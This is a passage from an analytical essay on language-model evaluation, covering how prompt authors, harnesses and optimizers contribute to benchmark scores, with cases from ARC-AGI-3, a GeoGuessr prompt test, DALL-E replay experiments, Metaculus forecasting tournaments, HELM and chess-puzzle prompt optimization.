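A questioner's knowledge can also reach the subject during the test, as it did with Clever Hans, a horse whose owner, Wilhelm von Osten, exhibited it in Germany in the early 1900s. Hans answered sums by tapping a hoof. In *Clever Hans*, the psychologist Oskar Pfungst describes fitting the horse with large blinders. Hans got 89% of 56 answers right when he could see the questioner, but only about 6% of 35 when he could not.

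The cue was a movement of the head. The questioner leaned slightly forward after asking, and the horse began to tap. At the right number the questioner's head jerked up a little, and the horse stopped. Von Osten made these movements without intending to, and people who didn't know what to look for never noticed them. When Pfungst gave the signals deliberately, he could make the horse tap any number.

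A weaker version of the experiment had misled several observers. With the smaller blinders that von Osten preferred, Hans was right in 24% of the 25 trials in which he certainly could not see the questioner, and in 72% of the 39 trials in which nobody could be sure. Von Osten counted the doubtful trials as unseen, which gave about 34 right answers in 64 and made it look as if Hans could answer half the questions without seeing the questioner.

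Kambhampati (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Reason and Plan?*, sees the same effect when a person keeps prompting a model until the answer is right. The model produces guesses, and a person who knows the solution rejects the bad ones, perhaps without meaning to help. He argues that credit for the final accuracy "falls squarely on the human in the loop".

A person can get impressive results from a model just by rejecting wrong answers and trying again. If each independent attempt has a 30% chance of solving a problem, and the person stops at the first correct answer, the chance of success within five attempts is 1 − 0.7⁵, or 83%, even though later attempts are no more likely to succeed than the first.

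Kambhampati suggests asking whether a person or a program sends the follow-up prompts, who certifies the final answer, and whether the prompts contain knowledge of the problem or merely urge another try. The last two kinds of prompt can overlap. A person who writes "Try again" only after wrong answers tells the model each time that its answer was wrong, even though the words contain no arithmetic. Sending the same words after every answer, right or wrong, would remove that information.

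He prefers to have a program check each plan against the rules. The score then measures the model and the checker together, and the pair can work on problems whose solution nobody knows, where a person who guides the model by knowing the answer can't help.

Kambhampati also concluded in 2024 that language models do not really reason or plan, but later models have made that conclusion outdated. Even *ARC-AGI-3*, which stresses what models still lack, says that current ones excel at reasoning. Kambhampati's point about credit doesn't depend on that conclusion, since a person can steer a capable model as easily as a weak one.

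### Does the gain survive on tasks the author never saw?

Taller stacks, fresh questions and large blinders all do the same job, which is to take away what the author knew and see whether the performance lasts. For a set of tasks T, let the gain from a careful prompt P* over a plain prompt P₀ be

G(T) = S(M, P*, T) − S(M, P₀, T)

with the model M, the harness and the scoring rule unchanged. The evaluator measures G once on tasks that the author used while writing the prompt and once on tasks that the author never saw. If the gain is large on the old tasks and close to zero on the new ones, the prompt mostly carried knowledge of the old tasks, or owed its place to luck.

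The new tasks have to differ from the old ones in a way that could make the prompt fail. The rule about dividing by 2, 3 and 5 works for every number from 6 to 48, so changing the range in the question from 23–37 to 25–45 would leave the gain intact and teach us nothing. A new stack of three blocks would also have been a poor test of the Blocksworld prompts.

The ARC Prize Foundation used this kind of reasoning when it originally barred harnesses from the official ARC-AGI-3 leaderboard. Every model received no tools and the same short prompt, which began "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win". The foundation did not want to measure "the amount of human intelligence that went into designing" a system for the benchmark. To demonstrate the problem, it released a harness that scores 100% on all the public games by replaying moves that people had made.

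The foundation also had researchers build more serious harnesses using three public games, ls20, ft09 and vc33, then tested the harnesses on the full public set of 25. A team at Duke University wrote one that let the model run Python code to search and rework the record of its past moves. On a variant of the game TR87, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 0% without the harness and 97.1% with it. Scores depend on the square of efficiency, so a model that needs ten times as many moves as the human baseline gets 1% for that level. At 97.1%, Opus 4.6 was playing about as efficiently as a good human newcomer. On another game, BP35, it scored 0% with and without the harness.

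By the foundation's own account, TR87 was not one of the three games that the harness's builders had, so the harness produced a huge gain on one game they had not seen and none on another. *ARC-AGI-3* nevertheless takes these results as clear evidence that gains on seen games do not carry over to unseen ones, and The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes the 97.1% as a result on a "known" game.

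That pattern fits a tool that is general in some respects but helps only in games that need it. Searching a record of past moves, for example, is useful in more than one puzzle. The two games are also extreme cases, and the average gain over all the games that the builders had not seen would be better evidence than either. Still, the two games show that a harness can turn failure into near-human play on one game without making the model a good player in general.

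The foundation also has an objection that testing on unseen games doesn't address. A harness full of strategies for ARC-style games might well succeed on new ARC games, but the foundation would still discount it because it wouldn't improve performance on anything else. How different the new tasks should be from the old ones therefore depends on the claim. New games can test whether a system plays ARC-style games well, but a claim that a model is generally intelligent needs a different kind of task.

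The Decoder reports that Chollet rejects the complaint that low scores only reflect missing harnesses. He argues that ordinary people solve the games without instructions or tools, so a general intelligence should need no special help either. This is a convincing reason to withhold handmade strategies, but a weaker reason to withhold memory. People remember their private thoughts from one move to the next, and restoring that ability to GPT-5.6 Sol, along with adding summaries of old history, nearly tripled its score in OpenAI's test.

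### Credit for a prompt that did nothing

An author can also get credit that belongs to the model. In April 2025 the journalist Kelsey Piper found that OpenAI's o3 was very good at working out where an ordinary photo was taken. She used a long prompt that she had built up from o3's mistakes. After each mistake, she asked o3 how it could have avoided it and added the answer to the prompt. Many people tried the prompt, got impressive results and took them as proof of what prompt engineering can do.

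Sean Goedecke, in *The famous o3 "GeoGuessr" prompt did not work* (2026), ran the missing comparison between the long prompt and a basic one about a tenth as long. He gave o3 200 photos from public collections, once with each prompt. The median error was 102.3 km with the long prompt and 83.2 km with the basic one. o3 placed 99 photos within 100 km of the right spot with the long prompt and 109 with the basic one.

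A difference of ten photos in 200 could be due to chance, so the test doesn't show that the long prompt hurt performance, but it does make a large benefit very unlikely. Some of the photos may have been in o3's training data, but that would have helped with either prompt.

The choice of model mattered more than the prompt. With the basic prompt, the newer GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 had median errors of 163.3 km and 156.5 km, nearly twice o3's. Most of the skill that people had attributed to the prompt was specific to o3.

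A model that is good at a task stays good under an elaborate prompt, so a user who never tries a plain one can easily credit the prompt for the model's ability. Asking the model whether the latest change helped doesn't settle the question because, as Goedecke points out, the answer will almost always be yes. His whole test took about six hours and cost $15.

### "But the model still does the work"

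Defenders of careful prompts can object, with some justification, that the author only gives advice and the model has to carry it out. With the same stacking prompt, GPT-4 solved 59.3% of the problems and Claude 3 Opus 24.5%, so the advice helped GPT-4 more. The TR87 result is also informative about Opus 4.6. *ARC-AGI-3* notes that the result rules out the explanation that the model couldn't read the game's grid or use its interface.

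The objection explains GPT-4's 59.3% but not the rise from 3.8%. The model was the same before and after, so the author's text caused the rise, even if a weaker model would have gained less from it. Which figure to report depends on the question. A government institute that wants to know what a skilled person could achieve with a model should include that person's help and describe it, while someone who ranks models by what they can do unaided should leave it out. Problems arise when a reader mistakes an assisted score for an unaided one.

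Another defense is that techniques supplied from outside a model can later be built into it. The ARC Prize Foundation expects this to happen to the best ideas from harnesses, if they are general enough. Its example is chain of thought, which began as a way of prompting GPT-3 and which OpenAI later built into o1. Similarly, Anthropic now recommends its models' built-in extended thinking over the "think" tool in most cases, because extended thinking has improved.

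Newer models also do well on the successor to the airline test. GPT-5.1 ranked first on OpenRouter's *τ²-Bench* page in November 2026, scoring 80.0% with the policy and the rest of the set-up held constant. The tasks have changed since 2025, so the score doesn't show how much of Anthropic's old advice a model now supplies for itself.

This history supports the test on unseen tasks, since a technique that works only on its author's examples is of little use to a general model. It doesn't change what older results measured. If GPT-3 needed a person to write out the reasoning for eight problems before it could do well, that help was part of its score, even if later models can do well without it.

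Help that a developer builds into a model is still the developer's contribution. The foundation checked Gemini 3 on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier benchmark of colored grids that models receive as numbers. The model's reasoning matched the numbers to the right colors, although the prompt had mentioned neither the benchmark nor the color code. The foundation inferred that ARC material was well represented in the model's training. By Chollet's standard, that skill is also bought, and giving every model the same plain prompt would not remove it.

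## How can the model's share of a result be separated from the author's?

Goedecke's test of the photo prompt was easy to interpret because each comparison changed either the prompt or the model, but not both. Usually both change together, because people rewrite their prompts when they move to a new model. If their results then improve, the cause could be the model, the rewriting or both. Separating the two effects requires testing at least one combination that few people would choose in practice, such as the new model with the old prompts.

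### Replaying old prompts on a new model

In a replay, the evaluator runs prompts that people wrote for one model, unchanged, on a second model. The evaluator then compares the results with those from prompts that people wrote for the second model.

Let M₁ be the older model, M₂ the newer one, and P₁ and P₂ the prompts that people wrote for each. If the questions, harness and scoring rule stay the same, the total gain splits into two terms:

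S(M₂, P₂) − S(M₁, P₁) = [S(M₂, P₁) − S(M₁, P₁)] + [S(M₂, P₂) − S(M₂, P₁)]

The first bracket is the model effect, the gain from running the old prompts on the new model. The second is the prompting effect, the further gain from switching to prompts that people wrote for the new model. The replay supplies the missing score, S(M₂, P₁).

The split is reliable only if the two groups of authors are comparable. If more skilled people happened to write for the new model, their skill would count as part of the prompting effect, so the evaluator should assign authors to models at random. Each prompt also has to make sense on its own, because a user's second message in a conversation responds to the model's first reply and may be useless after a different reply from another model.

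### Copying a picture

In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, Jahani, Manning and colleagues (2025) used a replay to study OpenAI's image generators DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3. In December 2023 they recruited 2,059 people online and showed each one of 15 target images, such as a marketing photo or a piece of graphic design. Participants had to reproduce the image by describing it to a model. The analysis covers the 1,893 people who submitted at least ten prompts and met the study's other conditions.

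Participants had 25 minutes and earned $4, plus $8 if their best image was in the top 20%. The researchers randomly assigned each person to DALL-E 2, DALL-E 3, or a version of DALL-E 3 in which GPT-4 first rewrote every prompt. Participants didn't know which version they had, or that software might alter their prompts. The models kept no memory of earlier attempts, so the researchers could later replay each prompt on its own.

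The researchers scored each prompt by generating ten images from it and measuring how similar each was to the target. They used CLIP, a neural network, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, then compared the lists by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists point in the same direction. A different measure, designed to match human judgments of similarity more closely, led to the same conclusions.

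Several weeks later, the team ran the prompts from the DALL-E 2 group and the ordinary DALL-E 3 group on both models. Rerunning all the prompts at the same time kept changes in the models since December from distorting the comparison. The table gives the average similarity relative to DALL-E 2 with its own users' prompts.

| Prompts from users of | Run on DALL-E 2 | Run on DALL-E 3 |
|---|---|---|
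| DALL-E 2 | 0 | +0.0084 |
| DALL-E 3 | +0.0020 | +0.0164 |

The total gain of 0.0164 is about a fifth of a standard deviation. The old prompts improved by 0.0084 on the new model, 51% of the total. The remaining 0.008 or so is the prompting effect, so Jahani and colleagues conclude that about half the improvement came from people adapting their prompts.

The estimate of one half is rough. The prompting effect has a p-value of 0.024, which implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.001 to 0.015. If we treat the total gain as exact, the prompts' share could be anywhere from 6% to 90%.

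There is other evidence that people adapted. DALL-E 3's users wrote prompts that were 24% longer on average, and the difference grew over successive attempts. The proportion of nouns and adjectives was almost the same in both groups, so the extra words probably added description. DALL-E 3's users also reused more of their previous prompt. The study didn't test which of these changes improved the images.

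The theory that accompanies the experiment is less convincing. Jahani and colleagues model a user who weighs the quality of the result against the effort of writing. The best amount of effort is ln(θs/k)/(θs), where θ is the model's capacity, s the user's skill and k the penalty for each unit of effort. They state that effort rises with the model's capacity, but under this formula it rises only while θs is below about 2.7k. When the penalty is small, a better model gets close to a perfect result with less writing, so the user should write less, and the prompting effect would be negative. The participants wrote more, which the theory predicts only if the penalty was large for them.

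Automatic rewriting did much worse than the participants' own adaptation. People whose prompts GPT-4 rewrote beat the DALL-E 2 group by only 0.0069, so the rewriting erased 58% of the gain from DALL-E 3 (95% confidence interval 40% to 76%). GPT-4 often added details or slightly changed the meaning, which might make a picture more attractive but doesn't help reproduce a target image. The 58% refers to the advantage over DALL-E 2. The images were only slightly less similar to the target than the DALL-E 3 group's, although MIT Sloan's *Study*, a news article about the research, describes the result as a 58% drop in performance relative to that group.

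The experiment tested a single upgrade between two image generators, both now several generations old, on a task with a clear target. Jahani told MIT Sloan that results might differ on open-ended tasks. The 50% figure therefore doesn't indicate how much prompts contribute to a language model's score today, but evaluators can use the same method with any model that takes prompts.

### Why the split depends on the order

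Even with perfect measurements, the replay would not reveal a single correct share for the model. An invented example with larger numbers makes the problem easier to see:

| | Old prompt | New prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Old model | 60 | 58 |
| New model | 68 | 76 |

Switching from the old model and prompt to the new ones raises the score by 16 points. If the evaluator changes the model first, the score goes from 60 to 68 and then to 76, so the model and the prompt each account for 8 points. If the evaluator changes the prompt first, the score goes from 60 to 58 and then to 76, so the model accounts for 18 points and the prompt for −2. Both calculations are correct, and both add up to 16.

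They disagree because the new prompt lowers the old model's score and raises the new model's. This could happen if the new prompt were a long, detailed set of instructions that only the new model could follow. The interaction between model and prompt is 76 − 68 − 58 + 60 = 10 points. Changing only the model adds eight points and changing only the prompt subtracts two, which together account for six points of the 16-point gain. The other ten appear only when both change, so they are attributed to whichever change is made last.

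One compromise is to average the two orders, which gives the model 13 points and the prompt three. This average, which game theorists call the Shapley value, divides the ten points equally between the model and the prompt. The convention is reasonable, but the four scores don't show that an equal division is right. The model's share of the gain is 50%, 81% or 113%, depending on the method.

The order also matters with the real data. Jahani and colleagues changed the model first, which attributes 51% of the gain to the model. If the prompts are changed first, DALL-E 3 users' prompts improve DALL-E 2's images by only 0.0020, which is not statistically significant, and the model accounts for the remaining 0.0144. The model's share is then 88%, and the average of the two orders is about 70%. The finding that users contributed half the gain therefore depends on the order chosen as well as on the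 data.

Sometimes the purpose of the comparison determines the order. In the invented example, a company switching to the new model should expect to gain eight points if it keeps its old prompts, 16 if it also rewrites them, and 18 if it was already using the new prompts. An evaluator who publishes all four scores lets each reader find the relevant difference. A single percentage is safe only when the interaction is close to zero, because then both orders give nearly the same answer.

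### Several authors writing for several models

The Jahani experiment had hundreds of authors for each model, so differences in their skill largely averaged out. A benchmark comparison often has one author or team per model, and then nothing averages out. A crossed design deals with this by having every author write a prompt for every model. Here is an invented result with three authors and two models:

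| | Model A | Model B | Author's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author 1 | 70 | 74 | 72 |
| Author 2 | 60 | 68 | 64 |
| Author 3 | 77 | 74 | 75.5 |
| Model's average | 69 | 72 | 70.5 |

Model B leads by three points on average, while the best and worst authors differ by 11.5 points. If A's developer had employed only author 3 and B's developer only author 2, the published scores would have been 77 and 68, and A would have seemed nine points better.

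The table also shows interactions between author and model. Author 3's average is five points above the overall average and model A's is 1.5 below it, so if the two effects added up, author 3 would score 74 with A. The actual score is 77, perhaps because this author knows A well. B leads A by four points with author 1 and by eight with author 2, but trails by three with author 3. Three authors are too few to be confident that B would lead with a fourth, and the standard errors have to reflect that.

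Adding a replay to the crossed design helps explain why an author did well. The evaluator runs each of the six prompts on both models, not just the one it was written for. If author 3's prompts do well on both, they probably contain something generally useful, such as a clearer statement of the task. If each does well only on its intended model, the author has adapted to the models' peculiarities. Authors also learn about the task as they work, so half of them should start with A and half with B, with the same time and budget for each.

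An experiment at the forecasting platform Metaculus comes close to part of this design, although it used an automated search instead of human authors. In 2025 Wilson, an engineer there, tuned prompts separately for three language models and tested them on 230 questions about future events. The scoring compared each forecast with the human users' forecast. Always answering 50% would score zero, and matching the human forecasts exactly would score 38.8.

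With the plain prompt, DeepSeek-R1 scored 20.3 and GPT-4.1 scored 15.0. The better of the two prompts tuned for each model raised GPT-4.1 to 21.5 and lowered DeepSeek-R1 to 18.1, so their order reversed. But the margins of error were about four to six points, so the reversal could be due to chance.

Wilson then ran the prompts tuned for GPT-4.1 on other models. They improved the scores of GPT-4.1 nano and o4-mini, which also come from OpenAI, and lowered those of Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1. Metaculus' *Analysis of Automated Prompt Engineering for Forecasting* tentatively concludes that a tuned prompt transfers better to models from the same provider. A fully crossed design would also require running prompts tuned for Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1 on the OpenAI models.

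GPT-4.1's own gain did not last. Metaculus' *AI Forecasting in 2026* reports that the tuned prompt averaged 2.76 points per question in a live tournament in fall 2025, compared with 4.71 for the plain one. This may be because the prompt search had rewarded agreement with human forecasters, while the tournament scored bots on what happened.

### House bots and entrants' bots

The best natural experiment for separating the model's contribution from the author's is probably the series of live tournaments that Metaculus has run since 2024. The bots forecast events that have not happened yet, so nobody can tune a prompt to the answers. Metaculus enters house bots that mostly share one prompt of about 30 lines and differ in their language model. They typically search the news, run the prompt five times and combine the forecasts. The other bots come from students, hobbyists and companies, who choose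 their own models and write their own prompts and harnesses.

Bots earn points on each question for being more accurate than their competitors. The table shows where the best simple house bot finished each season.

| Season | Place | Bots |
|---|---|---|
| Q3 2024 | 4th | 55 |
| Q4 2024 | 6th | 44 |
| Q1 2025 | 1st | 45 |
| Q2 2025 | 2nd | 96 |
| Fall 2025 | 14th | 134 |
| Spring 2026 | 18th | 173 |

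The house bot that won in the first quarter of 2025 used OpenAI's o1, and the runner-up in the second quarter used o3. Metaculus concluded that "models matter more than prompts". But most entrants avoided both models because of their cost. The house bots had a better model than most of their rivals, so their success doesn't show how much those rivals could have added to o1 or o3. Metaculus' *Q1 AI Benchmarking Results* acknowledges this uncertainty for o1.

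One entrant from that quarter allows a closer comparison. A hobbyist's bot, twsummerbot, used only GPT-4o and the smaller GPT-4o mini and came 8th. The house bot with GPT-4o came 44th out of 45. These results fill three of the four cells in a table like the ones above:

| | GPT-4o | o1 |
|---|---|---|
| House prompt | 44th | 1st |
| Hobbyist's system | 8th | Not entered |

Switching from GPT-4o to o1 gained 43 places with the house prompt, and switching from the house prompt to the hobbyist's system gained 36 places with GPT-4o. Without a result for the hobbyist's system running o1, nobody can tell whether the system would have helped o1 as much, or whether o1 already did most of what the system added. Rank is also a crude measure, since a small difference in score can move a bot many places in the middle of the field. And Metaculus picked out the hobbyist's bot after seeing the results,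 so luck may exaggerate the 36-place difference.

By fall 2025 most serious entrants had stopped economizing on models, and 34 of the 39 bot makers who answered a survey used a frontier model (one of the most capable available). The top five entrants running GPT-5 beat the simple GPT-5 house bot by 5 to 11 points per question. New models were raising the house bots' scores by about 0.9 points a month, so Metaculus estimates that a good harness is equivalent to around nine months of model progress. The same figures give a range of about six to twelve months.

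This comparison is the best evidence in the series for what bot makers add, because the main model is the same on both sides. It still somewhat overstates their contribution. The top five came from a large field, so some of their lead is probably luck. The makers could also improve their bots during the season, while the house bots stayed the same.

Metaculus' *FutureEval Bot Maker Survey* concludes that the choice of harness makes a much larger difference once everyone uses frontier models. The harness certainly accounts for more of the difference between bots in that case, but it would do so even if its effect on forecasts had not changed. If every entrant used GPT-5, the model would explain none of the ranking, even though replacing it with GPT-4o might make every bot's forecasts much worse. The model's share of the variation in a tournament depends on how much the entrants' models differ,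 so it can't be applied to another tournament.

In spring 2026, for the first time, no house bot reached the top ten. Metaculus' *FutureEval Spring Results* attributes the house bots' decline since fall 2025 to models becoming better at using forecasting harnesses. But the entrants may have had better models this time. The best house bot used GPT-5.1, while the ten highest-scoring entrants who answered the survey all used GPT-5.2 or newer in their final forecasts, and nine of them used GPT-5.4. Among the house bots, GPT-5.2 scored slightly below GPT-5.1, so a newer model doesn't guarantee better forecasts. Still, the results can't show how much of the entrants' lead came from their own work.

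Someone also has to choose the model's settings. Metaculus ran eight pairs of house bots that differed only in how much the model reasoned before answering, and the one that reasoned more won every time. In a ranking of house bots alone, GPT-5.1 averaged 11.3 points per question with high reasoning and 4.6 with the standard setting. That gap of nearly seven points is within the range Metaculus found for the gain from a good harness in fall 2025, although scores from the two rankings are not strictly comparable. Changing the search provider mattered less. Metaculus found no clear winner among eleven house bots that used DeepSeek-R1 with different search arrangements.

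Surveys of bot makers don't resolve the question either. In Metaculus' *What AI Forecasting Strategy Works Best*, which covers spring 2026, a bot's score had a correlation of 0.42 with using GPT-5.4 for the final forecast and 0.32 with hours of development. Neither correlation was statistically significant after correction for the 33 features tested. Even if they were, people who spend more time on a bot may also pay for a better model, so each correlation could partly reflect the effect of the other factor.

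Estimates of the gap have not changed much since. In November 2026 the blogger Scott Alexander put ordinary models about six months behind specialized forecasting systems (*The AI Forecasting Agenda*), at the lower end of the range from fall 2025. The latest tournament results (Wilson 2026, *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*) show a wide spread among the bots. The combined forecasts of the top ten bots were almost level with those of ten professional forecasters, while the combined forecasts of all 274 bots were 12 points behind. The two groups of bots differ in both their makers and their models.

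Metaculus could test the missing combinations of system and model by entering several systems, each with the same set of models. Some of the code is already public, including that of the winner from the second quarter of 2025. The test would have to use new questions to rule out contamination.

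## Is it fair to give every model the same prompt?

Metaculus' house bots are easy to compare because most of them share one prompt. Public leaderboards usually make the same kind of fixed-prompt comparison. In a per-model-prompt comparison, each model receives a prompt that someone chose or tuned for it, which is intended to make the prompts suit their models equally well.

### The case for a shared prompt

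In *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), Liang, Bommasani and colleagues introduced HELM, Stanford's collection of benchmarks, and argued for giving every model the same prompts. They wanted to measure the model itself rather than a system built for one task, so they kept the prompting method constant and gave all 30 models the same prompts with five solved examples. Until then, developers had chosen their own tests and conditions, and the average model had results on only 17.9% of HELM's core tasks. HELM raised that to 96%.

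With a shared prompt, no model gets a hint that the others lack, and anyone can repeat the comparison from one published text. Sharing a prompt also saves money and computing time. HELM used $38,001 in fees to test commercial models and about 19,500 hours of processor time to test open ones. Testing five prompts per model would have multiplied both by about five.

Liang and colleagues kept HELM's prompts simple partly to encourage developers to build models that respond well to ordinary language and don't need "model-specific incantations". On this view, a model that does well only after someone finds the right wording has a real weakness and deserves its low score. But they warned that some models might do better with other prompts, so a model could do poorly in HELM and well elsewhere.

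The choice of a shared prompt would matter little if rankings hardly depended on wording. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) provides some evidence for this. Paraphrasing the benchmark questions lowered most models' scores but largely preserved their ranking. However, the experiment did not vary the text around the questions, which is the part prompt authors write.

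### Two prompts, two winners

An invented example shows how a shared prompt can decide a comparison:

| | Prompt a | Prompt b | Own best prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 80 | 70 | 80 |
| Model B | 68 | 76 | 76 |

Model A leads by 12 points with prompt a, but model B leads by six with prompt b. Both comparisons give the two models identical information, and an evaluator could defend either as fair.

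If each model gets the prompt that suits it better, A leads by 80 to 76. The result no longer depends on which prompt the evaluator chose for both models, but each score is only the best among the prompts someone tried. If a third prompt raised B to 83, B would take the lead. The result therefore depends on how hard people searched for a good prompt for each model, and developers have a reason to search harder for their own models.

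### How prompt optimization works

One way to make the search equal is to have software do it. Prompt optimization is an automated search for the prompt that scores best on development questions, and an evaluator can run the same search for every model. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical procedure, which runs roughly as follows:

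1. The evaluator writes a starting prompt and sets aside held-out questions for the final score. The remaining solved questions are development questions, split into two halves.
2. The model answers the first half, and the software collects its mistakes.
3. A language model reads the current prompt and the mistakes, and proposes revised prompts.
4. The software scores the revised prompts on the second half and keeps the best.
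5. After a few rounds (at most three in that study), the model answers the held-out questions with the winning prompt. Only this score counts.

Some optimizers search for good worked examples instead of better instructions. They run the model on questions with known answers, save the replies that reached the right answer, and try different sets of these replies as examples in the prompt.

Sadjoli and colleagues give a GSM8K example of what such a search can find. Tom starts with 50 trees, plants ten a year and cuts down two a year, and after ten years 30% of the trees die. With the starting prompt, one model correctly calculated that 91 trees remained. But it ended its reply by stating that Tom had 91 trees "after 10 years", so the scoring rule, which used the last number in the reply, took 10 as the answer. With the optimized prompt, which included an instruction to highlight the final answer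 at the end, the model's reply ended in 91.

The model did the arithmetic correctly both times. Its benchmark score rose from 81.3% to 93.0%. One example can't show how much of that rise came from formatting, but the optimizer was at least partly compensating for a scoring error. A better scoring rule would have fixed that error for every model without separate prompts.

### "Step by step" for everyone

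In *Structured Prompts Improve Evaluation of Language Models*, Aali, Mohsin and colleagues (2025) tested HELM's practice by running six models on seven benchmarks, three general and four medical, with five prompting methods. The baseline was a standard HELM prompt with no worked examples and no request for reasoning. Another method put the same instruction into a structured template, and a third added a request to reason step by step. The last two methods were the optimizers BFRS, which searches for good worked examples, and MIPROv2, which searches for instructions and examples together.

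| Prompting method | Average score |
|---|---|
| Standard HELM prompt | 60.5% |
| Structured template | 61.4% |
| Template with chain of thought | 66.2% |
| Optimizers (average of the two) | 66.3% |

When each model got its best method, scores averaged about six percentage points higher than with the standard prompt, and the ranking changed on five of the seven benchmarks. Nearly all of the gain came with chain of thought. The optimizers added about a tenth of a point on average, although they lengthened the standard prompt by more than ten times as much as the template did.

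Aali and colleagues take the changed rankings as evidence against relying on one fixed prompt, but their detailed scores support a narrower conclusion. The table shows three of the ranking reversals they highlight, with a column for the results when both models use the chain-of-thought prompt.

| Benchmark and models | Standard prompt | Shared chain of thought | Each model's best |
|---|---|---|---|
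| MMLU-Pro: o3-mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 77.1 / 76.3 | 76.2 / 79.7 | 78.4 / 80.6 |
| GSM8K: Gemini 2.0 Flash / GPT-4o | 84.0 / 81.1 | 83.1 / 90.7 | 84.2 / 90.7 |
| MedCalc-Bench: o3-mini / Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 34.0 / 21.0 | 34.2 / 35.3 | 34.7 / 35.3 |

The shared chain-of-thought prompt produces all three reversals without any tuning for individual models, so the problem was the choice of shared prompt. On MedCalc-Bench, a test of medical calculations, o3-mini scored about 34% with every method, because it reasons before it replies whether or not the prompt asks for reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score rose by 14 points when the prompt asked for reasoning. A shared prompt without that request therefore suits o3-mini much better than Claude, and an evaluator can fix this by adding the request for every model.

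Some of the smaller reversals may be due to chance. The researchers ran each test once, the margins of error on these benchmarks are mostly two to three points, and they picked each model's best method by its score on the test questions themselves. They also limited replies to fewer than 200 tokens, which left little room for written reasoning, so the gain from chain of thought could be larger than they measured.

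The benefit also varied widely between models. The small open model Qwen3 4B gained 12.6 points, while o3-mini, the only reasoning model tested, gained 2.3. Most leading models now reason before replying, so the average gain of six points is a poor guide to how much they would gain.

### Rankings before and after tuning

Sadjoli and colleagues, most of whom work at the software company SAP, look at the question as a customer would. A company that builds a product will tune its prompt to the model it buys, so a ranking made with untuned prompts may lead it to choose the wrong model. The team tuned instructions for each of five models on eight tasks, three public and five from SAP's own business, and compared the rankings before and after tuning.

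They measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's tau. If there are no ties,

τ = (C − D) / N

where N is the number of pairs of models, C is the number of pairs that both rankings put in the same order, and D is the number that they put in opposite orders. Identical rankings give 1, reversed rankings give −1, and unrelated rankings give 0 on average. Across the eight tasks, the mean tau between the default and optimized rankings was 0.23. Five models form ten pairs, so about six pairs in ten kept their order, and chance alone would preserve five. The value ranged from −0.40 on a task in which the model plays a consultant to 0.95 on sorting requests to a digital assistant.

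A low tau can also mean that the models were nearly tied to begin with, so it is weaker evidence against fixed prompts than it sounds. On GSM8K, all five models started between 80.7% and 85.0%. The test had 300 questions, so each score has a standard error of about two points, and a different set of questions could have changed the ranking even with the same prompt.

Other changes are too large to be due to chance. One model's score for extracting data from delivery notes rose from 24.6% to 73.1%. In the team's example, its replies to the original prompt had empty values where there should have been data. As with Tom's trees, the optimized prompt got the model to answer in the required way.

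Several other limits make the figure of 0.23 hard to generalize:

- With only five models, one swapped pair moves tau by 0.2, and the team ran each search only once.
- None of the five was a reasoning model, the kind that gained least in the tests by Aali and colleagues.
- OpenAI's GPT-4o acted as the critic that guided every search for better instructions, and it also graded the replies on two of the tasks. The models are anonymous, so readers can't check whether one of them came from OpenAI too.
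- The test sets for SAP's own tasks were small, with 56 to 158 items. On one task, turning requests into database queries, the search used items from the test set, so the final score was not a held-out score.
- The published table repeats the optimized GSM8K scores in the rows for MMLU, so nobody can recompute the result for that benchmark.

The study shows that an untuned prompt can give a very misleading measure of a particular model's ability on a particular task. It is much weaker evidence that tuning usually changes the ranking of models that differ clearly in ability.

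### Chess puzzles

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (Lesort, López de Aberasturi Gómez and colleagues, October 2026) fills some of these gaps. The study tested eight models with six optimizers and ran each prompt search three times. It used half of a set of 1,118 puzzles from the chess site Lichess for the searches and held out the rest. A model solved a puzzle only if it found every move in the solution. All eight models started with the instruction "Solve the chess puzzle by finding the single best move", together with the position and a list of legal moves.

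The table gives the share of held-out puzzles solved, averaged over three runs.

| Model | Starting prompt | Best optimizer |
|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 Contributor | 31.9% | 32.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 31.7% | 31.7% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 26.3% | 33.9% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 14.5% | 16.3% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11.6% | 12.3% |
| Qwen3.8 27B | 8.5% | 10.4% |
| Jev 1.13 | 7.3% | 9.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 5.8% | 5.9% |

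After tuning, Flash Lite moved from third place to first. Its lead over Muse Spark could be chance, but its lead over Luna is larger than the variation between runs. The other models stayed in the same order, so 26 of the 28 pairs were unchanged, which gives a tau of 0.86. Sadjoli and colleagues found a much lower tau, 0.23, probably because the models here were much further apart before tuning.

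Four of the eight models gained significantly from at least one optimizer: Flash Lite, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Qwen3.8 and Jev. For Luna, one of the other four, two optimizers found nothing better than the original prompt, and the rest lowered its average. An optimizer that added worked examples lowered it to 23.2%.

The choice of helper model could have biased the result. The optimizers that needed a language model to write new instructions used Gemini 3.5 Flash, which, like Flash Lite, comes from Google. But two optimizers that only select worked examples, and use no helper model, still raised Flash Lite's score by six to seven points, so help from a related model is not needed to explain most of its gain.

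Lesort and colleagues also ran the tuned prompts on models they were not made for. Of 49 such combinations, 31 scored higher than with the starting prompt, 16 scored lower and two were unchanged. Flash Lite's prompt lowered the scores of five of the seven other models, so sharing it would have been unfair to those five. The prompt tuned for Jev, one of the weakest models, raised the scores of all seven others. With it, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 17.6%, higher than the average that any optimizer reached when tuning prompts for DeepSeek itself. So a good shared prompt can exist, and tuning a prompt for a model doesn't guarantee finding the best one available.

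The issue may be shrinking for the strongest models. *Compile as Hypothesis* (November 2026) found no gain from four families of optimizers on strong reasoning models, and three of five runs without safeguards ended with a prompt worse than the original. If tuning helps none of the compared models, giving them all the same prompt puts none at a disadvantage. But this isn't safe to assume, because in the chess results one of the top three models gained a lot from tuning and the other two did not.

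### Who writes an optimized prompt?

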